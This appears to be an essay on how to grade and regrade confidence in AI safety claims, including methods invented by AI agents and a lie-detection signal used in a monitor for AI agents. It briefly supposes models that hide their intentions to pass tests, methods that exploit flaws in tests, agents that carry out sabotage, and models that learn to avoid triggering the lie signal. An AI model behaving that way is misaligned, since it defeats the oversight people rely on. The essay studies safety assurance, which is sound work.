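Suppose an AI agent invents a new way to train safe models, and people test the results with experiments they designed, though they may not understand how the method works. To be as confident in it as in a method that people designed and understood, they need a reason to believe that passing those experiments means the method is safe. They have to ask whether a model could pass while hiding its intentions, and whether the method could have exploited flaws in the tests. They would ask mostly the same questions about a method written by a person, so for assurance purposes the automated plan amounts to an ordinary one and still needs a human argument for its safety.

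Alternatively, the agent could explain why its method is safe, and people could check the explanation. They would then need a reason to trust their own ability to spot a bad explanation, especially one that uses unfamiliar ideas. People who intend to rely on such checks should decide in advance what standard of evidence to accept and who will do the checking. A system of claim levels would be one way to do that.

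Even with automation collapse, AI can save time, because agents can write code, run experiments and search for counterexamples much faster than people can. Some results are also easy to check even if they were very hard to find. If a computer verifies every step of a mathematical proof, people need to trust the verification program and confirm that the theorem is the one they wanted, but they don't have to follow the proof. An agent could therefore do nearly all the work on such a claim, even at level A.

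Few claims about scheming are like that. The argument is strongest for the step from experimental results to a conclusion about a real model, which is also where Bowkis and colleagues expect people's judgement to be least reliable. Leaving this step to people does not make it safe, which suggests that companies should save their best reviewers for it. A grading scheme could help by freeing those reviewers from low-stakes claims.

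#### Regrading a claim when someone reuses it

A claim's level can rise long after the research is finished. Suppose the company's security team reads about the lie signal and builds it into the monitor for its AI agents. If the signal is false, the monitor may miss sabotage, so the claim rises from level D to level B. A year later, somebody writes in an overall safety assessment that the company would know if its new model were lying. The claim is now level A because the assessment has no other evidence on that point.

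The research hasn't changed in that time. Its authors checked it well enough for choosing experiments, and they may have left the company. Without a rule requiring regrading, each new user could assume the previous one checked it more thoroughly. Boeing made a comparable mistake when it extended MCAS to low speeds without updating the system's safety assessment.

At level B, the company would need to reproduce the signal using a different method and show that it appears when a model tells lies the researchers already know about. Level A would also require a reason to think the signal works on the new model, which might represent lies differently or have learned to avoid producing the signal. Repeating the research could take more work than doing it carefully in the first place. But the company would have to repeat it only for results that people reuse, and most exploratory results probably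 lead nowhere.

AI agents could help keep track. Finding every document that cites the lie signal is a well-defined task, and people can check the answer. It is harder to find a document that relies on the signal without citing it.

New models can also make an old claim unreliable even if nobody uses it for anything new. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic had also updated its threshold for automated research since its previous report. It may have had good reasons, but a company that can revise both its evidence and the threshold for requiring more should have someone else check the grade each time.
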